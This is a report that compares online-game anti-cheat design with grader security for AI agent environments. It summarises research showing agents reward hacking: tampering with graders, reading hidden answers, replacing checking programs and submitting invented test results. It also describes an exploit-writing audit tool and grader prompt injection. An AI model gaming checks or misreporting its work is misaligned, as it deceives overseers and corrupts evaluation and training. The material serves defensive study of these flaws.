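# Server-authoritative design for agent environments: what online-game anti-cheat does and does not teach

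## The parts of an online game and of an agent environment

In a server-authoritative online multiplayer game, one computer, run by the game's operator, keeps the true record of the game and decides what happens in it. The players' machines only send requests, such as to move left, fire or pick up an item. The design exists because players can cheat by altering any program on a machine they own. Most other defences against cheating, collectively called anti-cheat, work alongside it.

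People who build AI agents have run into a similar problem. An agent is an AI model that does a task by using tools, for example to run commands or edit files. Developers train and test agents on tasks that a program scores, and some agents have raised their scores by tampering with the scoring instead of doing the task. An agent that can access its scorer is roughly like a player who can edit the scoreboard. How much of the game developers' answer applies to agents depends on how well the parts of the two systems match.

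### Client, server and game state

The client is the program on the player's machine, and the server is the operator's machine. The game state is everything that is true in the game at a given moment, including each player's position, remaining health and items. The server is authoritative when its record of the game state overrides every other record.

*Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)*, an undated tutorial for game programmers, says developers can ignore cheating in a single-player game because it harms nobody else, but in a competitive game it spoils things for the other players. The tutorial's main rule is "don't trust the player". If a player alters the client's copy of their health to 10,000% while the server's copy is still 10%, the next attack kills them anyway. The server also controls position, because if the client could simply report a location, an altered client could jump through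 a wall. Instead, a client at square (10,10) asks to move one square to the right, and the server calculates the new position, (11,10), and sends it back. The client does little except pass on key presses and draw the picture.

The same division applies to evidence about cheating. *XGuardian* (2026), a paper on detecting cheats in first-person shooters, treats data collected on the client as open to tampering. But a cheat can affect a match only through actions that reach the server, where the operator can record them and the player can't alter the record.

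### Agent, environment and grader

Barber and Denain's article for the research group Epoch AI draws on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell training environments. It describes an agent environment as the set of actions a model can take, plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. A task adds an instruction and a grader, the component that checks whether the agent met the objective. In one example, the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website, and the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. People in the field distinguish tasks from environments in different ways. Here, "environment" includes the task and its grader.

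The agent usually works in a sandbox, a restricted computer environment such as a container or a virtual machine. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for software engineering. The agent must extend a small scripting language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2], which picks out every second letter, returns "ace". It gets the language's source code and a sandbox in which to change it and try it out. After the agent stops, tests run the modified language on expressions like this one and compare the results with the expected values, which are hidden data that the agent should not see.

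The software that connects these parts is usually called a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds. An agent harness lets a model act as an agent by relaying its tool calls and returning the results. An evaluation harness hands out the tasks, records what happens, runs the graders and adds up the scores. This report uses "harness" for both where the difference does not matter.

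Anthropic also distinguishes what an agent reports from the state it leaves behind. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's database. The database plays the same role as the server's copy in the health example. The check depends on how well the database is protected, because an agent that could write a reservation directly into it, without going through the booking system, would also pass.

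### One score, two uses

The grader's score has two uses. In reinforcement learning, a training method, it serves as a reward. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents in which each attempt runs in a fresh sandbox. A proxy between the agent harness and the model records every piece of text the model produces, along with its probability. The finished attempt and its reward go into a buffer, the trainer uses them to compute new weights, and the servers that run the model load those weights for later attempts. No step requires a person to read an attempt before the model learns from it.

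Barber and Denain explain that some common training algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Several of their interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model occasionally succeeds, at least once in 64 or 128 tries. This makes a weak grader risky on a hard task. If all the honest attempts fail and one dishonest attempt passes, training pushes the model towards the dishonest one.

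The other use is as a test result. The operator can use the same environment, but leaves the weights unchanged and reports how many tasks the agent passed. An employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In the scripting-language example, an agent that found the expected value could write a special case that returns "ace" for that one expression. The test would pass even though the language still could not pick out every second letter of any other string. In training, the model would learn from the false pass to look for expected values, and in a benchmark, the published score would be wrong.

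In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman discuss cheating on benchmarks for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the US standards institute. For measurement, they count a solution as cheating when it goes against the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no stated rule or could not have known better. This is the right test for a measurement because the score is equally misleading either way. They add that loopholes distort comparisons between models, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that does not.

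### The two systems side by side

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison between these environments and online games. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, comes closest, but only in calling its own defences an "anti-cheat system". The matching of parts below is therefore original to this report and is best judged by how well it fits.

| Online game | Agent environment | Role |
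| --- | --- | --- |
| Player's machine, with the client | Agent's sandbox | Where the untrusted party works and can change things |
| Input, such as a key press | Action, such as a command or a file edit | What that party sends or does |
| Authoritative server | Harness with grader | The operator's side, which runs the session and judges it |
| Match result | Reward or test score | What cheating would gain |

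The trust boundary separates what the operator controls from what the player can change. In an online game, it clearly lies between the player's machine and the server, because the two are physically separate and exchange only messages. In an agent environment, the operator has to build the boundary, because the sandbox, the harness and the grader may all run on the operator's own computers.

Grading most coding tasks requires running the agent's code, and Houlamy and colleagues find that most frameworks still trust results from an environment which that code controls. In the table's terms, this puts part of the server on the player's machine. You also can't tell from a component's name which side it is on. In *LEGO-RL*, the agent harness runs inside the sandbox, while the trainer that uses the rewards runs outside it.

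The server row is the weakest match of the four. A game server holds the whole game state, but in a coding task much of the state that matters is in sandbox files that the agent has been free to edit.

### The man at the end

Security researchers call the attacker in the first row of the table a "man at the end". *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) defines this attacker as someone with access to the device who can tamper with its hardware or software without restriction. The name plays on the better-known "machine in the middle", an attacker who intercepts network traffic between two parties. Encryption works well against an eavesdropper on the network, but much less well against an attacker who owns the machine that has to decrypt the message. Copy protection faces the same kind of attacker, and *Anti-Cheat* notes that many defences of this kind aim to slow or deter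 attackers and are not expected to stop every attack.

The typical game cheater is weaker than the definition allows. Collins and colleagues studied 80 websites that sell cheats by subscription, and estimated that between 30,000 and 174,000 people a month buy from them. A customer downloads the cheat and runs it on an ordinary copy of Windows, because a seller cannot practically ship a modified operating system to every buyer. The anti-cheat software may carry Microsoft's signature, which the cheat lacks, and run in the kernel, the part of the operating system with the highest privileges. Cheats were still on sale for all 11 games in the study, even though these advantages should in theory let the defender win.

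A game faces two kinds of attacker, the expert with full control of a machine and the customer who runs a bought cheat program on a standard PC. An authoritative server protects the state it holds against both, because this protection does not depend on any assumptions about the client. Software that inspects the player's machine has a fair chance only against the customer.

An agent in its sandbox looks more like the expert. It can often install programs, rewrite files and replace tools that the tests will later call. Houlamy and colleagues assume that an agent may know everything about how the grader works except the hidden data and any random choices used to generate the test inputs. They also assume that it can affect grading after it has stopped, through code it leaves behind for the grader to run. However, an agent in a sandbox does not own the computer, and the operator can delete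 the whole sandbox when the run ends.

### Contest graders

Houlamy and colleagues present SplitBench, their system for defending agent graders, as an application of privilege separation, the old security practice of giving each component only the access it needs. Their review of related work covers benchmark audits, evaluation frameworks, sandbox technology and the automatic graders of programming contests, but does not mention online games.

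Contest graders are the systems most similar to agent environments. At an event such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contestant submits a program. The grader compiles it, runs it on secret test inputs under time and memory limits, and checks the outputs. The grader therefore has to run code written by the person it is grading, and coding agents present the same difficulty. In *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, Forišek (2006) proposed that organisers design a contest system as they would any secure computer system. Mareš (2021) updated the subject in *Security of Grading Systems*, drawing on experience on the Olympiad's technical committee.

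From 2010, Olympiad contestants no longer had to read and write files. Instead, they wrote functions that called, and were called by, a small piece of checking code. Mareš gives the example of a guessing game in which the checking code picks a secret whole number between 0 and a million, and the contestant's program must find it with at most 20 questions of the form "is it less than this?". The checking code held the secret number and the count of questions, but it ran in the same process as the contestant's program and shared its memory, so a dishonest program could access both.

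In response, organisers gave the internal parts of the checking code names that were hard to guess, and had the code write a secret string at the top of the output to show it was authentic. Mareš acknowledges that this made cheating more difficult and easier to spot, but reports that some attempts still succeeded. Mareš concludes that two such programs cannot be properly separated inside one process, and that trying to patch the arrangement is futile.

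For a task that reads input and produces output, Mareš recommends that the grader check the answer outside the sandbox, after the submitted program has stopped. For an interactive task, a separate grader process should hold the secret and respond to the program's queries over a narrow channel. This channel may be too slow for tasks that need a very large number of exchanges, and Mareš notes that the faster alternative needs more study. Compilation should also run on the untrusted side.

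Even a correct boundary leaks a little information if the grader returns feedback. In one example, contestants see the time and memory their program used on each test, and Mareš calculates that a submission could use these figures to leak about 13 bits per test case. That is far too little to copy the secret inputs, but enough to reveal their size.

This advice fits coding agents well, but Houlamy and colleagues identify a limit. A contestant submits a single program, so the grader knows what it has received, whereas a coding agent submits a modified environment in which any file may have changed. The operator must first decide which of those changes count as the agent's work.

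## How an authoritative game server works

During play, an authoritative server repeats a cycle many times a second. It receives the players' inputs, simulates the game, checks the inputs and settles any conflicts between them, stores the new state, and sends updates to the clients (Webb and Soh, 2008, *A Survey on Network Game Cheats and P2P Solutions*).

### One update cycle

Suppose a player wants to sell a sword to a shop. The client sends a request that names the action and the item. The server checks its own records to see whether the player owns the sword and is in the right place to sell it. If both checks pass, the server removes the sword, adds the money and stores the result; otherwise, the sale does not happen. Lehtonen (2020), in the master's thesis *Comparative Study of Anti-cheat Methods in Video Games*, gives these two checks as examples of what a server should verify.

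The server then sends out the new state, but not all of it to every player. The seller's client gets the new balance, another player in the shop may only see that the sword has gone, and a player in a distant town gets nothing. In games where thousands of people share one world, a server can withhold an enemy's position from any player who can neither see nor hear that enemy, as *Addressing Cheating in Distributed MMOGs* (Kabus, Terpstra and colleagues, 2005) notes.

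The server also has to check timing. The game designer Raph Koster explains in *How to hack an MMO* that some developers mistakenly let the client enforce the waiting time between two uses of an ability. A player who controls the client can then skip the wait.

### Requests and results

The server can make these checks only if the client sends requests, but some games let the client send results instead. Lehtonen describes a mobile strategy game in which the player's device runs each battle and then sends the server a message with a field for whether the player won. The server has no record of the battle to check the result against, so an altered client can report a win every time.

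In Lehtonen's corrected version, the client sends only actions, such as "attack", and the server runs the battle. The server rejects impossible actions, so a cheater who edits a message can only swap one permitted action for another, which any player could do by pressing a different button.

A grader that trusts results from inside the agent's sandbox is in the same position as the server in the first version of the strategy game.

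### How far a player can move

Developers are most tempted to accept the client's results for movement, because a character's position changes constantly and players notice any delay. Suppose a character runs at 5 metres a second and the server updates the state 20 times a second. The character can move at most 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 metres in one update.

If the client sends only "forward", the server adds 0.25 metres to its own record and has no reported position to check. When the client sends a position instead, the server has to compare it with the last one. If the last position was 10 metres and the new one is 13, the client has reported a 3-metre move that should take 12 updates, so the server rejects it and sends back the old position. Koster describes this kind of test as "you can't move that far that fast". Players call the resulting jerk backwards rubber-banding.

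Network delay complicates the test. If an honest player's messages are delayed by 200 milliseconds, the character has run an extra metre by the time the next one arrives. To avoid punishing players for a poor connection, the server has to allow 1.25 metres in a single update. It still rejects the 3-metre jump, but a cheat can now jump 1.25 metres at any time.

How much this helps the cheat depends on how the server applies the limit. If it allows up to 1.25 metres in every update, an altered client can run at 25 metres a second, five times the proper speed. A better rule is a running allowance that grows by 0.25 metres with each update, shrinks by the distance covered and never exceeds 1.25 metres. The average speed then stays at 5 metres a second, and the cheat gains only an occasional burst of an extra metre, though in a shooting game that can be enough to get round a corner.

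Besides the distance a character moved, the server has to check whether the path was clear. Koster explains that servers often sample a character's position instead of following every step. If an altered client ignores a correction and then reports a point just beyond a wall, the move may be short enough to pass the distance check, and the character goes through the wall.

A stricter server can avoid the tolerance. When messages go missing, many games estimate a character's position from its last known movement, which is called dead reckoning. Webb and Soh point out that if the server makes its estimate binding, a player gains nothing by holding messages back to see what opponents do first. Honest players with bad connections suffer, though, because their characters keep running in a direction the players may no longer want.

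### Why games hand authority back

The simplest authoritative design is slow to respond. In an example from *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)*, a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel each way, so nothing moves on the screen for a tenth of a second after the player presses a key. The tutorial describes this delay as noticeable and a delay of half a second as unplayable. The simple design works well for poker or a turn-based strategy game, where the delay doesn't matter much.

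A client with authority over its own character can show every movement immediately. *Dealing with latency*, part of the Unity game engine's documentation, acknowledges this advantage but warns that a malicious player could forge messages to claim that they had killed everyone else. It still considers client authority reasonable for games where nobody has a reason to cheat.

Server cost is another reason to trust the client. Kabus and colleagues cited estimates from the early 2000s of about $800,000 for servers to support 30,000 simultaneous players, plus $100,000 a month for bandwidth. Lehtonen notes that cloud computing has since made running the simulation centrally much cheaper, but still sees a case for trusting the client where internet connections are unreliable or expensive, such as in parts of Southeast Asia.

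Roblox, a platform where users build and publish games, has by default let players' clients run part of the physics simulation. According to Roblox's *Network ownership, movement validation, and physics*, the server gives each client control over the physics of loose objects near its player, which spreads the load and makes the game more responsive, but a cheater can use this control to teleport, fly or change speed.

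Peer-to-peer games have no central server. *How to Hurt the Hackers* (Pritchard, 2000), written by a developer of the strategy game *Age of Empires*, explains how such a game can still resist false claims. Every player's machine runs a full copy of the game. When a player gives an order, the machine sends it to the others as a request, and each one checks the request against its own copy before carrying it out. The machines also compare summaries of their game states from time to time, and they can drop a player whose summary differs from all the rest.

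This lets each honest machine reject invalid changes, so an altered client can't change the game for anyone else. It also puts every player's hidden game information on every machine, and it can be slow. Webb and Soh report that a round can take three times the delay between the two slowest players in one secure version, where all players must commit to a move before anyone reveals theirs.

Kabus and colleagues proposed dividing a large world into regions, each refereed by the machines of several players whose characters are elsewhere. The referees must reach agreement even if some of them are cheating, which requires many extra messages. In another of their proposals, one machine runs each region and keeps a signed log, which the operator later replays to look for cheating. This takes less work during play, but the operator may have to undo the effects of a cheat long after it happened.

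### Prediction and correction

Games can reduce the delay without giving up the server's authority. The client predicts the server's decision and shows the prediction immediately, while the server makes the actual decision. Roblox's *Server authority model* describes how the client handles wrong predictions.

Suppose a character in the invented game stands at 10 metres and the player holds down the forward key. The client immediately draws the character at 10.25 metres, then at 10.50 and 10.75 on the next two updates. The server's response to the first input arrives after 100 milliseconds. If it gives the position as 10.25 metres, the client's prediction was right and the player notices nothing.

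But suppose another player set off an explosion that pushed the character back by a metre, so the server's answer is 9.25 metres. The client returns to that position and reapplies the two later inputs, bringing the character to 9.75 metres. The player sees a sudden shift of one metre. The client could not have avoided the error, because it had no information about the explosion. For this reason, the company's page on *server authority* describes mispredictions as normal, and adds that in a well-tuned game the corrections are usually too small to notice.

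A cheater can alter the client's prediction, but this changes only what the cheater sees. Koster describes a player who blocks the server's corrections and walks through a wall. The player can look around the parts of the map already stored on the client, but on the server the character has not moved, and other players still see it where it was.

Large games still differ in how much they leave to the client. In Roblox's *Server Authority*, a company engineer writes that a default Roblox client simulates its own character and sends the server the resulting position. The engineer believes that Bungie used client authority over characters in *Destiny* and *Destiny 2* for more than a decade, then moved to server authority for *Marathon*, a shooter released in March 2026. Bungie's *Marathon: Networking and Security* describes the game's servers as fully authoritative over "key combat and looting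 actions", and Geek Culture quotes a longer list from the studio that also includes movement. Bungie adds that no network or security model can guarantee perfection.

### "Never trust the client"

The best-known statement of the principle is in Koster's *The Laws of Online World Design*, a collection of advice for developers: "Never trust the client. Never put anything on the client." The law adds that the client is "in the hands of the enemy". Koster thinks that phrase may have come from another designer, Kelton Flinn. Bartle (2013), who co-developed the first MUD, an early kind of text-based online world, reports in *Old Laws* that when students are asked each year to choose the five most important laws in the collection, they consistently include this one.

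According to Koster, developers keep breaking the rule because storing most of the world on the player's machine saves bandwidth, shortens loading times and improves performance. Koster writes that developers create the weaknesses themselves because "we want to trust the client".

An unnamed commenter on Koster's post *Never trust the client* describes how *World of Warcraft* may have checked movement after the fact. By this account, the server accepted whatever position each client reported, even in mid-air, which spared players most of the rubber-banding common in other games. When cheaters began to exploit this, Blizzard, the game's developer, recorded all movement on the server, later searched the records for characters that had flown, teleported or run impossibly fast, and banned the players in large groups. Some of them were honest and had combined several legitimate effects to run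 faster than the search program allowed. The account is not Blizzard's, but it illustrates a real risk of checking afterwards. An incorrect rule in a later search can get an honest player banned, whereas in a live check it would pull them back a few steps.

The commenter called the approach "trust, but verify" and suggested extending it by having clients keep detailed logs of their actions, which the server could inspect when it had reason to. Another reader objected that the server would then just be trusting the client's log instead of the client's position, and that the server must do the verifying. The commenter agreed, and said the server could compare a suspicious log with its own records, because checking everything all the time takes a lot of computation.

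### Pritchard's rules and classes of cheat

Pritchard's article is one of the earliest accounts by a professional developer of cheating in online games. Its nine rules begin with the warning that any online game will attract cheats, and will attract more as it becomes more successful. Cheaters try to keep their methods secret from developers. Nothing on their computers is secure, including the game's files and memory, and they can intercept and change any message sent over an open line. No cheat is harmless, because people find inventive ways to exploit a small loophole as fully as possible. Honest players would like the game to warn them of possible cheating.

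Another rule is that obscurity is not security. Pritchard once refused to give a young player the specification of a graphics file format used in *Age of Empires*. Three days later, the player sent him the complete specification, having worked it out from the files.

The remaining rule is that everything in a client-server game depends on trust in the server. Pritchard was thinking of games that let players run their own servers, where the host can secretly change the rules.

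Pritchard also sorts cheats into six classes. The last column of the table shows what an authoritative server does about each.

| Class | Example from Pritchard | Effect of an authoritative server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authoritative clients | An altered game announces that its player has 10,000 hit points | Stops the cheat if the server checks the claim or keeps the value itself |
| Information exposure | A program reads every player's stocks of food and gold from memory | Protects only the data that the server withholds |
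| Reflex augmentation | A program aims for the player | Little, because the inputs are legal |
| Bugs and design loopholes | A "stop" command meant for a villager also refills a farm with food | None, because the server applies the faulty rule |
| Environmental weaknesses | During a network failure, a player cancels the same building many times and gets a refund for each | Depends on whether the server rejects duplicates |
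| Compromised servers | A clan's own server reduces the damage its members take by 20% | None, because the cheat is in the server |

The farm example shows that authority over the state doesn't guarantee good rules. The game checked that "stop" was a valid command for a villager, but the player had also selected a farm, and the command reset both. Roblox's *Ship Fair And Competitive Games with Server Authority* makes a related point to developers who worry that the server will reject a special dash or flying ability. The server runs the developer's own scripts, so it permits any movements those scripts permit.

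### Lehtonen's experiment and scores

Lehtonen built a small game to show what happens when a server omits a check. Three players take turns guessing a number between 0 and 100, and after each wrong guess the server tells them whether it was too high or too low. The server holds the number and normally checks that each guess comes from the player whose turn it is. Lehtonen removed this check and ran a script that submitted every possible number without waiting for a turn. The cheating player won because one of the guesses had to be right.

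The server still kept the secret number and checked every guess correctly, but the attack worked because only the client's screen now enforced the rule about turns. Lehtonen concludes that a single line of code would have prevented it. The game is tiny, so the result doesn't show how often commercial games have such flaws, but it does show that one rule missing from the server can be enough to make an attack possible.

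*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) presents this as a before-and-after experiment in which the client first reports the outcome of a battle and the server later recalculates it. The review combines two parts of the thesis. Lehtonen used diagrams to explain the battle example, and the game he attacked was the guessing game.

The review does reproduce Lehtonen's scores correctly. They run from 1 to 4, and 4 is always best, so a high score for overhead means that the method slows the game very little. These are some of the methods:

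| Method | Resistance to tampering | Ease of implementation | Lack of overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not trusting the client | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Statistical methods on the server | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Kernel-level anti-cheat | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Encrypting network traffic | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Checking files by hashing | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Hashing calculates a short fingerprint of each file to show whether anyone has changed it. It is the easiest of these methods to bypass. Kernel-level software does best among the defences on the player's machine. Lehtonen based the scores on the literature and on experience with the small game, so the difference between a 3 and a 4 is a matter of judgement.

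The two low scores for not trusting the client have practical causes. The server must simulate and check everything, which uses processing power and network capacity. Developers must also find every place where the game relies on the client, and can easily miss one. Lehtonen warns that changing the whole architecture of a game designed around client authority may be too difficult and slow to be worthwhile.

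### What authority leaves open

Even a server that checks every rule has to send the client some information before the player should see it. Lehtonen explains that in a fast shooter, clients often hold the positions of opponents who are still behind a wall. If the server waited until two players came into view of each other, one might receive the message a few milliseconds before the other and could win the fight as a result. A wallhack, a cheat that shows opponents through walls, uses information that the client has received legitimately, and it doesn't have to send the server anything unusual.

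A program can also produce legal inputs. Pritchard describes aiming proxies, programs that sit between the client and the server and turn the player towards a target just before each shot. The game allows both turning and firing, and a proxy can run on a separate computer, where software that inspects the player's machine will not find it. The first proxies for the shooter *Quake* were crude, and players noticed opponents firing out of their own backs. Developers responded with a server add-on that banned players whose aim was implausibly accurate, and later proxies added enough random error to stay below its threshold. Webb and Soh conclude that neither client-server nor peer-to-peer games have a complete solution to this cheat.

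Lehtonen considers an extreme form of server authority, in which the whole game runs on the server and the player receives only video. This would leave almost nothing on the player's machine to alter, and Lehtonen rates it the most effective way to prevent cheating. But the thesis also describes bots that read the screen and simulate key presses and mouse clicks, which would work on streamed video too. The server can check whether an input is allowed, but the input does not show whether a person or a program made it.

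Koster argues that if developers trusted nothing on the player's side, they could no longer base a game on spotting something on the screen or reacting quickly, because players could use a program to do both. Koster thinks this might lead to cleverer games, but admits that it probably won't happen, since players like fast movement and elaborate graphics too much to give them up.

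## What agents do when they can reach the grader

Many agent environments lack the protection that an authoritative server gives a game. The grader runs in the sandbox where the agent has just worked, or it runs elsewhere but accepts what the agent's code reports without checking it.

### Graders that trust the sandbox

In SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, the agent gets a real bug report from GitHub and writes a patch to fix the bug. The harness applies the patch in a container and runs the project's tests there. It also restores the official test files, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. However, as Wang, Li and colleagues explain in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), the harness leaves any extra files the agent has added, and these can change the results that the test program reports. It accepts those results, so an agent can pass almost every task without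 fixing anything.

This is the same mistake as in Lehtonen's strategy game, where the client reported its own wins. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very hard software projects, has a similar flaw. Its harness reads the final score from a place where the agent could already have written one.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and traced them to eight classes of flaw. They then audited ten benchmarks. For each class, the last column of the table lists the benchmarks where it was a main way to get a false score.

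| Flaw class | In plain words | Main route in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can find the reference answer in a file or online | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Remote code execution into the grader | The grader runs something the agent wrote as part of its own program | NetArena, AgentBench |
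| Prompt injection of an AI judge | An AI model does the grading, and text in the agent's answer can act as instructions to it | None |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for certain words or numbers and accepts any answer that contains them | WebArena |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task itself | MLE-Bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes a report, log or score that the agent could have altered | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
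| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task does not need, such as administrator rights | None |

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, as an example of both isolation failure and misplaced trust in output, because the tests run among the agent's files and the harness accepts the result as given. Excessive permissions rarely produce a false score alone, but they can make another flaw much easier to exploit.

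Isolation failure and trust in untrusted output are forms of client authority, so the game developers' remedy applies most directly to them. Weak string matching and gaps in the grading logic are more like Pritchard's farm, where the game itself applied a faulty rule. A grader with those flaws would still give false passes on a separate machine.

### What an auditor can do

In May 2026, the same team released BenchJack, a system that uses an AI coding agent to attack benchmarks. BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code to find the points where the grader handles something controlled by the agent being tested. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw, with some help from ordinary code-scanning tools. Finally, it writes an exploit, a program designed to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark the official way and can use only the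 information and actions available to a model during a real run.

The ten benchmarks contain about 8,600 tasks and cover programming, machine learning, web browsing, desktop computing and network management. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, a mixed collection called AgentBench, it passed fewer than 90% of tasks overall but passed every task in one section.

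A few flaws cause most of the score inflation. BenchJack found that most flaws affect either one task or the whole benchmark. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks for agents, so a flaw in one task can raise the score by about 1.1 percentage points. A flaw in how all 89 share an environment with their graders can raise it to nearly 100%.

The count of 219 flaws is weaker evidence than the near-perfect scores. An AI system found and counted the flaws, which vary in severity, and some can't be exploited on their own. The scores came from running the exploits against the benchmarks' own graders, but they show what an attacker can achieve when it has read the grader's code and is trying only to exploit it. They don't show that the scores AI companies have published are false.

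### Agents told to cheat

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested attackers that could not read the grader's code. They gave 1,860 tasks from five collections of command-line tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told each model to find a shortcut that would pass the grader without solving the task.

4,848 attempts passed. Some models had solved the task honestly despite the instructions, so an AI judge reviewed the passing attempts and classified 3,632 (75%) as reward hacks. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false positives.

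The hacks came from 409 environments, 22% of the tasks in the audit. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the models found exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks, or 53%. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), the later version 2.1 includes revisions to 28 tasks after a community review and contains fewer unknown exploits.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset containing the same number of hacks and 2,352 honest attempts for comparison. All six researchers also worked on the audit. They count 331 environments instead of 409, which would make the share 18%. They also point out that these exploits are specific to each task, so the operator cannot remove them by repairing the shared harness. BenchJack's most powerful exploits used flaws in the shared design, which may partly explain why its score on Terminal-Bench was so much higher.

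One task can have several weaknesses. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Different attempts passed by installing fake packages, starting a fake process, or replacing the program the grader used to check the screen sizes. In another task, the agent had to write a script that diagnosed faulty disks. The agent's script ignored the diagnostic data and gave each disk a ready-made report based on its file name.

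The 22% is a share of environments, not a rate of cheating, because an agent can complete a vulnerable task honestly. Attackers with more time or access to the grader's code might also find exploits in some of the other 78%.

### Agents given no such instruction

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that some models hacked their graders without being asked. According to Wang and colleagues, the report found reward hacking in more than 30% of evaluation runs with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now older models. Among other methods, the models inspected the grading program while it was running and replaced parts of its code. Zeng and colleagues cite the same report as evidence of reward hacking in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, so the rate may not apply to other kinds of work.

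METR also tested whether different instructions would help. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

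Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests small samples, perhaps 20 runs per prompt. The differences between the rows may therefore be due to chance, but no instruction brought the rate close to zero.

METR has found similar behaviour in newer models. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of software tasks. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In July, OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. It isn't clear whether more capable models generally cheat more often. The coding company Cursor found that they do, except among GPT models, while the SpecBench paper found the opposite.

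### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. The prompt tells the agent to complete the task and does not mention cheating or monitoring. The tasks involve processing data, investigating faults in system logs, making programs faster and rebuilding records from several files.

A grader outside the sandbox checks the answer, and a separate program searches the record of the run for six kinds of exploit:

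- using leaked information
- tampering with the grading
- faking intermediate steps
- exploiting the way the grader reads the output
- tailoring the answer to visible tests
- disrupting the grader

An agent can get the right answer and still have used an exploit. In one task, o3 had to find a set of identification numbers in logs, which would take about eight tool calls if done honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers next to the logs and copied the answers in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a machine learning model. It worked out that the visible checker never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty file with invented test results. The checker accepted the submission, but the outside grader recomputed the results and found that they were invented.

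Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The hard tasks have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks than the standard ones, but offer the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
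| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because each model did only a few hundred graded steps and chains of steps. A result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. The rise on hard tasks is more convincing because it appears in all 13 models. Successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. Thaman suggests that agents turn to exploits when honest work becomes long compared with the shortcut.

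### Reinforcement learning and longer tasks

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, and the gap was large in all four task families. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue the score by any available route, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training.

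Thaman found that at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models trained most heavily to reason through reinforcement learning cheated more often than the same company's other models. Those models may also be more capable, which could itself affect how often they cheat. Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of the training of the Claude 4.5 models, which had the lowest cheating rates, so it doesn't make a high rate inevitable.

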